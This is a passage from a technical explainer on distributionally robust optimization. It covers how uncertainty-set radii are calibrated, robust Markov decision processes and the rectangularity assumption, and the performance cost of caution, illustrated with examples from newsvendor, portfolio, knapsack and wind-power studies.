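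Designers can therefore draw on decades of work on penalty weights. According to Blanchet and colleagues, profile inference gives a weight similar to the one in the LASSO literature, without requiring the designer to know how noisy the outcomes are. In a regression, over-conservatism means shrinking the slopes too far. As $r$ grows, they move towards zero, until the shop forecasts the same sales whatever the weather.

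The equivalence does not fully hold for quantile regression with Wasserstein distances that average a higher power of the distance moved, which Zhang and colleagues also study. The robust and penalized models then have the same slopes, but the robust one also shifts its baseline prediction in the cautious direction. In one simulation with 30 predictors, the correct baseline for the 90% level was 6.4. With 30 observations, the average estimate was 1.8 from ordinary quantile regression, 3.6 from the penalized version and 6.6 from the robust version. With 100 observations, the robust version overshot at 7.6, while the penalized one reached 5.4. Zhang and colleagues report that the robust version still had the lower loss on new data, because the loss at that level weights predictions that are too low more heavily.

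### Tuning on the data

Many designers choose the radius by cross-validation. They split their data into, say, five parts, compute the robust decision for each candidate radius from four of them, and measure how well each decision does on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served once as the test, then keep the radius with the best average result.

Cross-validation chooses the radius directly for performance and needs no constants, but it gives up the guarantee on the certificate. It also cannot account for a risk that is missing from the record. If the project's first ten attempts all succeeded, every held-out part contains only successes. Any radius below 8 leads the agent to back the project and scores 10, while any larger radius scores 2, so cross-validation gives no reason for caution. Yet if the true loss probability were 0.267, ten straight successes would still occur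 about 4.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared three radii in a simulated quantile regression, with 10 to 10,000 observations and 100 trials at each size. Five-fold cross-validation selected the first. The second, which a designer could not know in practice, had the lowest loss on 10,000 fresh observations. The third was the smallest whose certificate held in at least 95% of trials. All three shrank at about $n^{-1/2}$, so more data did not widen the relative gap between the radius that performed best and the one that made the certificate reliable. The result may not carry over to harsher conditions, because the noise was normally distributed and the data distribution did not change between training and test.

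A designer can instead use the bootstrap to seek coverage. The designer draws $n$ observations from the record with replacement, measures the Wasserstein distance between this resample and the record, repeats this many times, and uses the 95% quantile of the distances as the radius. This assumes that a resample differs from the record roughly as much as the record differs from the true distribution. The assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in a finite sample, and in several dimensions it can be badly wrong. About 63% of the original observations reappear in a typical resample, and the probability on them has little or no distance to travel, whereas a continuous true distribution has nearly all its probability in the gaps between observations.

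### Learned and conformal radii

If a designer has faced many similar problems before, a statistical model can learn to predict the radius from features of each problem, such as the sample size and the volatility. Conformal calibration then corrects the prediction. The designer keeps $T$ problems out of the training and computes the error on each one, which is the true distance minus the predicted distance. The designer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and adds the one in position $\lceil 0.95(T+1)\rceil$ to the prediction for the new problem.

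The proof is a counting argument. If the new problem is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the correction. This holds for any sample size and any learned model, however poor. But the designer must know the true distance in the old problems, which usually means simulating them. The 95% is also an average over problems. With fewer than 19 calibration problems, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the radius is infinite.

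*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* tests these rules on a simulated newsvendor problem, with five families of demand distribution and 20 to 500 observations, and on a simulated portfolio of five assets with 25 observations. Every rule except the fixed radius had a coverage target of 95%.

| Rule for the radius | Newsvendor coverage | Newsvendor mean radius | Portfolio coverage | Portfolio mean radius |
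|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.0% | 0.029 |
| Learned, no correction | 95.6% | 10.0 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned, conformal | 95.5% | 10.0 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 100.0% | 1.119 |

Conformal calibration achieved its intended coverage on average. In the portfolio problem, it raised coverage by 14 percentage points with only a slightly larger radius, which was still about an eighth of the fixed one. In the newsvendor problem, however, coverage ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand family and sample size.

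In the portfolio problem, better coverage did not lead to better decisions. All four rules had practically the same regret, the gap between the chosen decision's true performance and the best possible. Their certificates also held in every estimated case, even for the bootstrap, whose ball never contained the true distribution. The portfolio coverage figures rely on an approximate distance, which differed from the exact one by about 25% on average in ten checks. That error is too small to explain the difference between the bootstrap and conformal radii, since the bootstrap radius was only about a fifth of the conformal one.

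In the newsvendor problem, the bootstrap rule had a regret of 0.68, compared with 1.22 for the other rules. The difference came from the centre of the ball, which was the observed distribution for the bootstrap rule and a fitted model for the others. The bootstrap rule's smaller radius did not contribute because, according to the study, the radius has no effect on the best order in this problem.

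The conformal guarantee can fail when new problems differ from the old ones. In another experiment, a conformal radius around a model that predicted returns from market conditions reached 94.7% coverage under familiar conditions. Coverage fell to 76.2% in one range of conditions absent from training, and to 19.4% when the model had the wrong form. In a simulated market that changed abruptly, a fixed conformal rule covered only 59% of 1,500 time points, but a rule that widened the radius after each miss covered 95% and took 123 observations to recover after the change.

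The same study also tested the rules on returns from 49 US industries, rebalancing monthly from December 2007 to December 2025. Only 12 past periods were available for calibration, so the correct conformal radius was infinite and the study had to use a learned radius with a safety margin. With the margin, the ball contained the next month's returns 94% of the time, up from 77% without it. The resulting portfolio was split almost equally among the industries. It earned 10.4% a year, and its largest fall from a peak was 55%. The bootstrap portfolio, whose ball never contained the next month's returns, earned 9.0% a year, and its largest fall was 48%.

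The rule with far better coverage suffered the larger loss. Investing equally in every asset protects an investor from relying on poor estimates, but not from a fall in the whole market. The portfolios also used balls with different centres, and the uncertainty ranges of their returns overlapped, so this history does not show that either radius was better.

For some tasks, such as finding a threshold that a robot's prediction error will rarely exceed, the designer can use conformal prediction instead of a ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares how the two methods set this threshold from past errors. Conformal prediction picks a slightly higher-ranked past error, while the Wasserstein method takes the error at the original rank and adds the radius to it. If large errors are rare and far apart, moving up even one rank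 can raise the threshold a lot, which a well-chosen radius may avoid. However, a certified radius requires knowledge of the distribution that the conformal correction doesn't need.

### Separate radii for separate regions

A single radius lets the adversary concentrate its changes in one place. Suppose half of a delivery firm's customers live in the north and half in the south, and the radius is 1 kilometre, averaged over all customers. The adversary can leave the south unchanged and move every northern customer by 2 kilometres, although sampling error would rarely be so lopsided. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space into regions and give each its own limit. If each region's limit is half a kilometre, again averaged over all customers, the adversary can move the northern customers by only 1 kilometre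 on average.

The designer now has to choose several numbers instead of one. Papagoudis and Boskos use computation to enlarge the limits until the set reaches the desired coverage over a chosen class of distributions. In their simulations, sets with local limits could give better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls with the same coverage. These sets have no finite-sample guarantee yet, because the Fournier-Guillin bound controls only the total distance. Their coverage therefore depends on whether the true distribution resembles the chosen class. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) also uses held-out data to change the shape of the set, because a badly shaped set needs a larger radius to include the true distribution.

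## How are uncertainty sets chosen for agents that act over many steps?

In a robust MDP, each state-action pair has its own distribution over next states, so the designer needs an uncertainty set for each pair. The earlier methods for choosing a radius still apply to each set separately. But small allowances for error at every step can add up to a very large one over a whole task, and the data are spread over many pairs, some of which the agent may have rarely tried.

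### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner solves an MDP by working backwards from the value of later states. Let $V(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$, $R(s,a)$ the reward for action $a$ there, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The robust version adds a minimum over the uncertainty set:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

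*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) derived this equation independently. A computer solves it by starting from any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.95$ about 90 rounds reduce it a hundredfold.

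The inner minimum is usually easy to compute. In a total variation ball, the imagined adversary moves probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest, until the shift reaches the ball's radius. For KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the problem to a search over a single number, and the whole method requires only a logarithmic factor more computation than ordinary planning.

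### Why the sets have to be rectangular

The equation is correct only if the adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choices at other states. This is the rectangularity assumption. Iyengar's proof applies it to the return, which is the first reward plus all later rewards. Because the choice of model for the first step does not restrict the later choices, the worst case for the whole plan can be found by taking the worst case for the later steps and then for the first step. Repeating this split at each step gives the equation.

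The assumption can make an agent too cautious when one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a drone flies out and back, and each leg fails with probability 0.1 in still air. An unknown steady wind raises the failure probability of one leg by up to 0.08 and lowers the other's by the same amount. The drone completes the trip with probability at least $0.82\times0.98\approx0.80$, barely below the 0.81 for still air. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a headwind on both legs, which lowers the worst-case probability to $0.82^2\approx0.67$.

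Designers accept this because the alternative is much harder to compute. Grand-Clément proves that, for convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is rectangular. For general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a network has a route that visits every node once and returns to the start, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Some non-rectangular sets reduce this difficulty by linking the adversary's choices only in limited ways.

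The assumption has two common versions. In the equation above, the adversary chooses a model separately for each state and action, and some fixed action in each state is then optimal. In the weaker version, the adversary still chooses separately for each state but must use one model for all the actions in that state. This can make the agent less conservative, though it may need to randomize its actions to benefit.

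Rectangularity concerns different states, but a model must also specify whether the adversary can choose new transition probabilities when the agent returns to the same state. Nilim and El Ghaoui consider both an adversary that must keep its first choice and one that can change it at every step. Fixed probabilities are easier to estimate, but the planning problem is easier to solve when they can change. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore build the set as if the probabilities were fixed and plan as if they could change. This can only make the plan more cautious. With discounting and no final step, it adds no caution, because the agent faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, so the same choice is still the worst.

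The standard planner also gains nothing from learning. In the earlier coin-toss example, an agent with memory could learn after one round which action led to the good state. Grand-Clément shows that this advantage disappears if the adversary may swap the actions every round. It also disappears if the set contains every mixture of the two models, because the adversary can then pick the even mixture, which leaves nothing to learn. The usual L1, KL and Wasserstein balls all contain every mixture of their members. An agent that uses them separately at each state plans as if experience would never narrow the set. Iyengar calls the rectangularity assumption "not always appropriate" and considers it especially troublesome for problems with no final step, though he thinks the effects are less serious when the agent must use the same rule at every step.

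### A radius from counts

The standard way to set the radius from data uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. This distance is twice the total variation distance, so it can't exceed 2.

Suppose the agent has $n$ independent observations of what follows one state-action pair, and let $P_0$ be the observed frequencies. If the L1 distance between $P_0$ and the true distribution $P^*$ is at least $r$, then for some group of next states the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by at least $r/2$. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to $e^{-nr^2/2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S$ groups, so

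$$\Pr\big(\|P_0-P^*\|_1\ge r\big)\le 2^S e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

This is Weissman's inequality, in a slightly loosened form. With $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs, and a designer who wants every set to contain the truth at once, except with probability $\delta$, allows each pair a failure chance of $\delta/(SA)$. Solving for the radius gives

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

For 20 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.66 with 100 samples per state-action pair and 0.21 with 1,000. With probability at least 95%, the policy's true return is then at least as high as its worst-case return over the uncertainty set.

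About two thirds of the logarithm in this example comes from the $2^S$ groups, and the share grows with the number of states. Increasing the number of states from 20 to 200 raises the number of samples needed for a radius of 0.21 to about 6,900 per pair, and the total from 100,000 to 6.9 million. A designer who knows which three states each action can lead to can replace $2^S$ with $2^3$, which lowers the radius at 1,000 samples to 0.14. But this removes protection against every transition the designer has ruled out.

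Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each transition probability its own interval, because such intervals describe statistical error poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets defined by KL divergence, with the observed distribution as the first argument, and choose the size of the set by resampling the data or by a large-sample approximation.

### How caution compounds

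Suppose one of the 20 states is a permanent failure, and the agent has 1,000 samples of every pair without a single transition into it. The L1 radius of 0.21 allows the adversary to take about 10% of the probability from other states and move it to the failure state. The adversary can do this at every step, so the worst-case probability of failing within 20 steps is

$$1-(1-0.104)^{20}\approx0.89.$$

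If the project from the earlier sections takes several steps, any of which can fail, the agent still prefers the safe option once the overall failure probability reaches 0.267. After 100,000 observations without a failure, an agent using this radius would accept a two-step task but refuse a three-step one.

To check how much of this caution the data justify, a designer concerned only with the failure state can bound its probability directly. If an action leads to failure with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta/(SA)=0.0005$ gives the largest $p$ consistent with seeing no failures, at the same confidence level.

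| Samples per pair | L1 radius | Worst-case failure within 20 steps, L1 ball | Worst-case failure within 20 steps, direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 89% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 49% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 19% | 0.15% |

The direct bound also compounds over 20 steps, but it starts much lower. Hoeffding's inequality allows as much error for an event that has never happened as for one that happens half the time, even though 1,000 attempts without a failure justify a much smaller margin. As a result, the L1 bound on the failure probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the direct bound shrinks like $1/n$. Reducing the 20-step figure to 5% takes about 3,000 samples per pair with the direct bound and 1.6 million with the L1 ball.

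A KL set like the one Nilim and El Ghaoui use falls between the two. If its radius is $r$, the adversary can move $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to a state that has never occurred, so the agent avoids failure for $T$ steps with probability $e^{-rT}$. With 1,000 samples, the chi-square rule, corrected for 100 pairs, gives a radius of about 0.023, which makes the probability of failure within 20 steps 37%. But the rule is least reliable for states with no observations.

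Rectangularity adds further over-conservatism, whichever bound is chosen. Each radius in the example is set so that sampling error exceeds it in at most one dataset in 2,000. In the worst case, every state along the agent's route has an error as large as its radius, in the most harmful direction.

### How much data a robust policy needs

The radius may also have to cover a mismatch between environments, which more data do not reduce. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a treatment policy learned from one hospital's records and used in another. The designer then fixes the radius in advance and uses data only to estimate the centre of the set. One can then ask how many samples it takes to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

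Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a simulator that can sample every pair equally often, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from the samples and then solves the robust Bellman equation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary planner needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples in total, while a robust planner with a total variation radius $r$ needs

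$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,r\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do better on the hardest problems. The robust planner therefore never needs more data than the ordinary one, and for a large radius it needs less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.1, it needs about a tenth as much.

It is free only in terms of samples. The saving arises because the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability $r$ at every step, whatever the agent does. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest values of any state. The robust Bellman equation gives $M\le1+\gamma[(1-r)M+rm]$ and $m\ge\gamma m$, and subtracting the second from the first gives

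$$M-m\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-r)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 without robustness, but by only about 9 with a radius of 0.1. Smaller differences take less data to estimate, but the agent also plans as if its discount factor were about 0.89, so it gives little weight to benefits far ahead. $\varepsilon$ measures the shortfall in worst-case return, so the result does not show how well the policy does if the nominal model is right.

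The conclusion reverses for chi-square balls. When the radius is around 1, Shi and colleagues prove that a robust planner needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much data as an ordinary one, which is 100 times as much for $\gamma=0.99$. A chi-square ball lets the adversary multiply small probabilities. At a radius of 1, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the nominal model can rise to about 1%. A planner with 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of never having seen the event, in which case its estimated ball excludes the event. The planner therefore has to estimate very small probabilities well. A total variation ball does not require this, because the adversary can add the same amount of probability to any outcome.

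At other chi-square radii, the amount of data known to be sufficient is larger than the amount known to be necessary. The amount known to be necessary rises, falls and then rises again as the radius grows, and is proportional to the radius when the radius is very large.

Earlier results were looser. The bound of Yang and colleagues for L1 balls grows with $S^2$ and becomes infinite as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary planning. Shi and colleagues proved a bound with neither property for total variation, which equals L1 distance up to a factor of 2. For KL balls, the bound of Yang and colleagues includes a factor of $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability, so a single transition with probability 0.001 makes this factor at least a million. Their bounds are also larger when the adversary must choose one model for all the actions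 in a state, by a factor of $A$ for L1 balls and $A^2$ for chi-square balls. They attribute this to the analysis having to cover more policies, since the best policy may be random. These are upper bounds, so some of the difference may come from the proofs.

### Penalties for actions that the data barely cover

A simulator can sample every pair equally, but pairs usually appear unequally in a log of past behaviour. Shi and colleagues extend their results to fixed datasets by replacing $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the data. In the example with 100 pairs, the bound rises a thousandfold if one pair makes up 1 in 100,000 records, and it is infinite if a pair is missing from the log.

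Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of learning a policy from such a log without trying anything out. An ordinary planner is prone to the optimizer's curse here, because the actions with the fewest records have the noisiest estimates and some of them look excellent by luck. Designers counter this by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of poorly covered actions. The penalty follows from the L1 ball. Moving $r/2$ of the probability can lower the expected value of the next state by at most $r/2$ times the range of $V$. Since the radius is proportional to one over the square root of the count $n(s,a)$, the agent can use

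$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s')V(s')-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

as a cautious estimate of the action's value. The coefficient $c$ now does the work of the radius.

Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 2,000 trips by the usual route, with an estimated value of 7, and 20 trips by a shortcut, with an estimated value of 8.5. The robot takes the shortcut if the coefficient $c$ is below about 7.5 and the usual route otherwise. If values range over 10 units and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the L1 formula for 20 states and 5 actions gives $c = 33$, and the robot would not take the shortcut until the log contained about 215 trips by that route.

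Much of that coefficient comes from guarding against errors in the whole distribution, although the agent only needs the average of $V$. If $V$ were fixed in advance, the $2^S$ term would drop out and the coefficient would be about 19. But the agent computes $V$ from the same data, so the simpler bound does not strictly apply. Shi and colleagues handle a similar dependence with a leave-one-out argument, checking how much the estimates would change without the data from one part of the problem.

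When there are too many states to count visits to each one, designers often train several models on the same logged data and penalize an action according to how much the models' predictions differ. The penalty's coefficient does not correspond to a confidence level, and the penalty can be too small where the models make similar errors.

### Choosing the coefficient without trying the policy

Designers often find the theoretical coefficient too cautious and look for a smaller one. An offline designer can't choose among values of $c$ by running the policy each one produces. Choosing the value with the highest penalized estimate doesn't work either, because a larger penalty can only lower the estimate and the rule therefore always selects $c=0$.

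The remaining option is to estimate each policy's return from logged data, which is called off-policy evaluation. Yang and colleagues list three approaches. One, the direct method, fits a model to the log and computes the policy's return in that model. If this is the model the planner used, the estimates repeat the planner's errors and again favour $c=0$. A model fitted to held-out records makes separate errors, but it also has few records of the actions that are rare in the log. Holding out half of the robot's log would leave ten shortcut trips for planning and ten for checking.

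Importance sampling avoids the model by giving more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. It works poorly on long tasks because few logged runs match the new policy at every step. If the logged behaviour chose the new policy's action half the time at each step, only about one run in a million would match for 20 steps. Doubly robust methods combine a model with these weights, which can reduce the error but can't replace data missing from the logs.

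All three are most reliable for policies that resemble the logged behaviour, which are the policies a large coefficient produces. The case for a smaller coefficient depends on the actions with the least evidence. One response is to accept a bolder policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return exceeds the logged average. This replaces $c$ with a confidence level, which is easier to interpret but is still a choice about caution. Another is to reuse a coefficient that worked on a similar task with a simulator, which assumes that the two tasks' logs have similar gaps.

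Recording more trips under the cautious policy does not shrink the penalty that keeps the robot off the shortcut, because the robot takes only the usual route and the count for the shortcut stays at 20.

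## How much performance does caution cost?

The delivery robot that keeps to its usual route gives up 1.5 per trip if the shortcut is as good as it appears from the log, but gains from its caution if the shortcut is really worth less than 7. Some studies measure the performance lost to caution under the nominal model and others measure it in the true world, so their percentages are hard to compare.

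### Why a little caution is cheap

Suppose a farmer chooses how much land $x$ to plant. Each unit of land earns an uncertain amount $Y$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and working the land costs $x^2/2$. The expected payoff, $x-x^2/2$, is highest at $x=1$, where it is 0.5. If the farmer plants 0.91 units instead, the expected payoff falls by less than 1%, because the curve is flat near its peak, while the variance of the payoff, $x^2$, falls by 17%. Larger reductions sacrifice more of the expected payoff. Planting half a unit lowers the variance by 75% but the expected payoff by 25%.

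Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that this pattern is general. They don't fix a radius. Their imagined adversary can choose any re-weighting $Q$ of the data but pays for moving away from the nominal model, so the agent solves

$$\max_x\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[f(x,Y)]+\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_0)\Big\}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the adversary can't move at all, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. For small values, $\lambda$ has about the same effect as a KL radius of $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the payoff. Let $x_\lambda$ be the decision the agent reaches from $n$ observations. On a new observation from the same true distribution, its payoff satisfies

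$$\mathbb E[f(x_\lambda,Y)]\approx\mathbb E[f(x_0,Y)]-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}C+\frac{\lambda\rho}{2n},$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_\lambda,Y)]\approx\mathrm{Var}[f(x_0,Y)]-2\lambda C+\frac{\lambda\theta}{2n}.$$

Here $C=g^\top H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the covariance between the payoff and its gradient at the best decision, and $H$ is how sharply the expected payoff curves downwards there. The constants $\rho$ and $\theta$ describe how caution changes the effects of sampling error. The variance falls in proportion to $\lambda$, but the mean falls only in proportion to $\lambda^2$, apart from the small $\rho$ term. For the farmer $C=1$, so at $\lambda=0.1$ the formulas predict that the mean falls by 0.005 and the variance by 0.2. The exact figures are 0.004 and 0.17.

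If the designer shrinks the radius like $1/n$, as the chi-square rule does, $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The loss in expected payoff then shrinks like $1/n$, but the reduction in variance shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so with more data the agent loses less expected payoff for each unit of variance it removes.

The theorem requires that the payoff be smooth and strictly concave in the decision, that the agent be able to adjust the decision in small steps, and that the observations be independent draws from the distribution that will later determine the payoff. The project from the earlier sections fails the second condition because the agent either backs it or doesn't, so the performance lost to caution under the nominal model jumps from 0 to 5 at a single radius. The theorem also covers only small $\lambda$.

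The value of lower variance depends on the agent. If the model is right and only the average matters, the farmer has given up some of the average payoff and gained nothing. Gotoh and colleagues argue that reducing the spread protects even someone who doesn't mind risk, because an expected payoff with a wide spread is sensitive to errors in the model.

When $\rho$ is positive, a little caution even raises average performance, but this effect shrinks as data accumulate. Henry Lam later proved a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2025). For sufficiently smooth problems with large samples, no data-driven method, robust or otherwise, gives a first-order reduction in the nominal decision's shortfall from the best possible decision.

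Gotoh and colleagues found a small gain of this kind in a breast tumour classifier fitted to 569 records. At $\lambda=0.2$ the average log-likelihood on resampled data was 1.1% better than without robustness, and its variance was 33% lower. At $\lambda=0.4$ the average was back to the non-robust level and the variance was almost 40% lower.

In their portfolio example, an investor divides money among ten US industries after seeing only 50 months of returns. Every positive $\lambda$ lowered the average utility, but at $\lambda=3$ the loss was 0.07% and the variance fell by 42%. The investor's utility from a monthly return $R$ is $-e^{-R}$, which is close to −1 in an ordinary month, so the loss is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 a year. Many investors would accept that for a 42% cut in variance.

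They judged values of $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 reasonable. Uncertainty sets with 90%, 95% and 99% coverage correspond to $\lambda$ values of 55, 58 and 63, where extra caution lowers performance a lot but variance only a little. A designer choosing among these usual confidence levels is therefore choosing among three nearly identical, very cautious portfolios. On three later periods of 50 months each, those portfolios had low variance but substantially lower average utility. As in the earlier example with 20 categories, much of the excess caution comes from covering the whole distribution.

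### A budget for how much can go wrong at once

The subject's best-known phrase comes from Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004), which considers problems where a plan must satisfy constraints with uncertain coefficients. Soyster's method protects against every uncertain coefficient taking its worst value at the same time. Bertsimas and Sim protect against at most $\Gamma$ of them doing so, and call $\Gamma$ the *budget of uncertainty*. At $\Gamma=0$ the plan is the nominal one, and when $\Gamma$ equals the number of uncertain coefficients it is Soyster's.

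If the $n$ coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, the chance that the plan breaks a constraint is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. A sharper approximation says that a chance of 1% requires

$$\Gamma\approx1+2.33\sqrt n .$$

The designer has to guard against errors in about 34 of 200 uncertain coefficients (17%), but only about 105 of 2,000 (5%). This share falls as the problem grows because large independent errors rarely coincide in the same direction.

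Their main example is a knapsack problem. Someone chooses among 200 items to carry the greatest total value within a weight limit of 4,000, and each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its estimate. The best nominal load is worth 5,592. Full protection lowers this by 5.5%. A budget of 36.8, which guards against about 37 overweight items, lowers it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.57%. In rough terms, the items weigh about 24.5 each, so this budget requires leaving about 90 units of capacity free, a little over 2% of the limit, while full protection requires leaving about 9% free. Value falls by a smaller percentage than capacity in both cases because the packer drops the items with the least value for their weight.

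The cautious packer gives up cargo whatever the true weights are. But the nominal plan nearly fills the weight limit on paper, so its actual load exceeds the limit about half the time. If an overweight load has to stay behind, the nominal plan's 5,592 is a poor baseline for measuring the loss. The guarantee also depends heavily on the errors in the weights being independent. A budget of 37 would not protect against a faulty scale that makes every item seem 10% lighter than it is.

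The loss in this example is also small partly because there are many small items. If two equally valuable items each fill exactly half the knapsack, a packer who guards against either one being slightly overweight must leave one behind and lose half the value. *On the Robust Knapsack Problem* gives the exact maximum loss across all instances for every combination of budget and uncertainty.

### Why the largest set is not the most robust choice

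An agent with a larger uncertainty set has a guarantee against more models, but its worst case isn't necessarily better once it sees data. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) give a small example in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, with replacement, and guesses the share of black balls. The payoff is 1 minus the squared error. A planner who guards against every possible urn, whatever the draws show, always guesses one half, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 if the urn is all black. Reporting the share in the sample gives an expected squared error of at most 0.005. Of the rules they compare, the one with the lowest maximum expected squared error, 0.0038, moves the sample share about 13% of the way towards one half.

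The rule that ignores the data is about 65 times worse in its own worst case than a mildly cautious rule, because the extreme urns the first rule is designed to guard against are also the easiest to recognize from the draws.

Blesch and Eisenhauer apply the same test to a robust MDP. A depot manager decides every month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine, without knowing exactly how many miles the bus will run. The problem and the mileage records come from a 1987 study by the economist John Rust. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs above Rust's estimates so that mileage would matter to the decision. The uncertainty sets are KL balls with a chi-square radius at a confidence level the designer picks.

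In the first comparison, the manager has already seen the data. If the true mileage pattern is the worst one in the 95% set, the nominal policy does about 14% worse than the manager expected. However, a cautious policy beats the nominal one only if the true pattern is some way from the estimate. For the policy built for 50% confidence, the true pattern must be at least as bad as the worst case at 20% confidence. For the policy built for 95%, it must be at least as bad as the worst case at 50%.

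They then evaluate the policies before any data arrive. They take a grid of possible true mileage patterns, draw 100 samples of 55 observations from each, compute a policy from each sample at confidence levels from 0 to 100%, and simulate each policy's performance under the true pattern. No confidence level is best for every pattern, so the choice depends on how the designer combines the results. The best level is 36% if the criterion is the lowest average performance over all patterns, and the nominal policy is the worst choice by that criterion. The best level is 10% if the criterion is the largest regret over all patterns. The nominal policy is best if every pattern counts equally.

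Even a designer who cares only about the true worst case would therefore choose a confidence level far below the customary 95%. Part of the reason may be that rectangularity adds extra caution by letting the mileage pattern vary between states, when here a single pattern applies in every state. The 36% figure is specific to this depot and its costs, but in other settings too, the set with the strongest guarantee on paper can have a worse true worst case than a smaller set.

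### Stocks and wind power

Historical data record only one course of events, so how good a cautious agent looks depends on what happened. In *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty*, Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023) trained neural networks to trade five large US technology stocks daily, using prices from January 2010 to September 2018. They tested the strategies in a falling, a volatile and a rising market. One set of strategies maximized profit alone, and the other also penalized variance. The table gives the total profit in each period for different Wasserstein radii.

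| Radius | Falling | Volatile | Rising | Falling, with penalty | Volatile, with penalty | Rising, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.04 | −0.32 | 0.85 | −0.56 | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.36 | −0.55 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

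Neufeld and colleagues recommend an intermediate radius, such as 0.05. The strategy with that radius did better than the non-robust one in both difficult markets and still made money in the rising one. At 0.3 the strategy barely gained or lost anything, much like the frozen robot. They also write that the non-robust strategy was the most profitable in the rising market because that market resembled the training data. It was the most profitable only without the variance penalty. With the penalty, the strategy with radius 0.01 earned three and a half times as much.

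That same radius lost money in the rising market when there was no penalty. Such erratic results suggest that luck, in the training or in the market, explains a good part of the differences. The case against a radius of zero is stronger than the case for any particular alternative. Caution also reduced profit in the rising market when sets of normal distributions replaced the Wasserstein balls. Without the variance penalty, an intermediate radius cut that profit from 0.68 to 0.04.

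In wind power trading, caution slightly raised average revenue. A wind farm has to sell its output a day ahead and pays a penalty if it delivers too much or too little, depending on whether the grid as a whole has a surplus or a shortage. Pinson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers*, tested robust offers for a group of French wind farms over 600 days, using earlier data to choose the radius, which sets how cautious the offers are. A producer with perfect forecasts would have earned €31.63 per megawatt-hour, and the ordinary strategy earned €29.25. The robust strategies earned between €29.34 and €29.36, closing 3.8% to 4.6% of that gap. They did at least as well as the ordinary strategy about three quarters of the time. For a 100-megawatt wind farm, the best of them would add nearly €40,000 a year.

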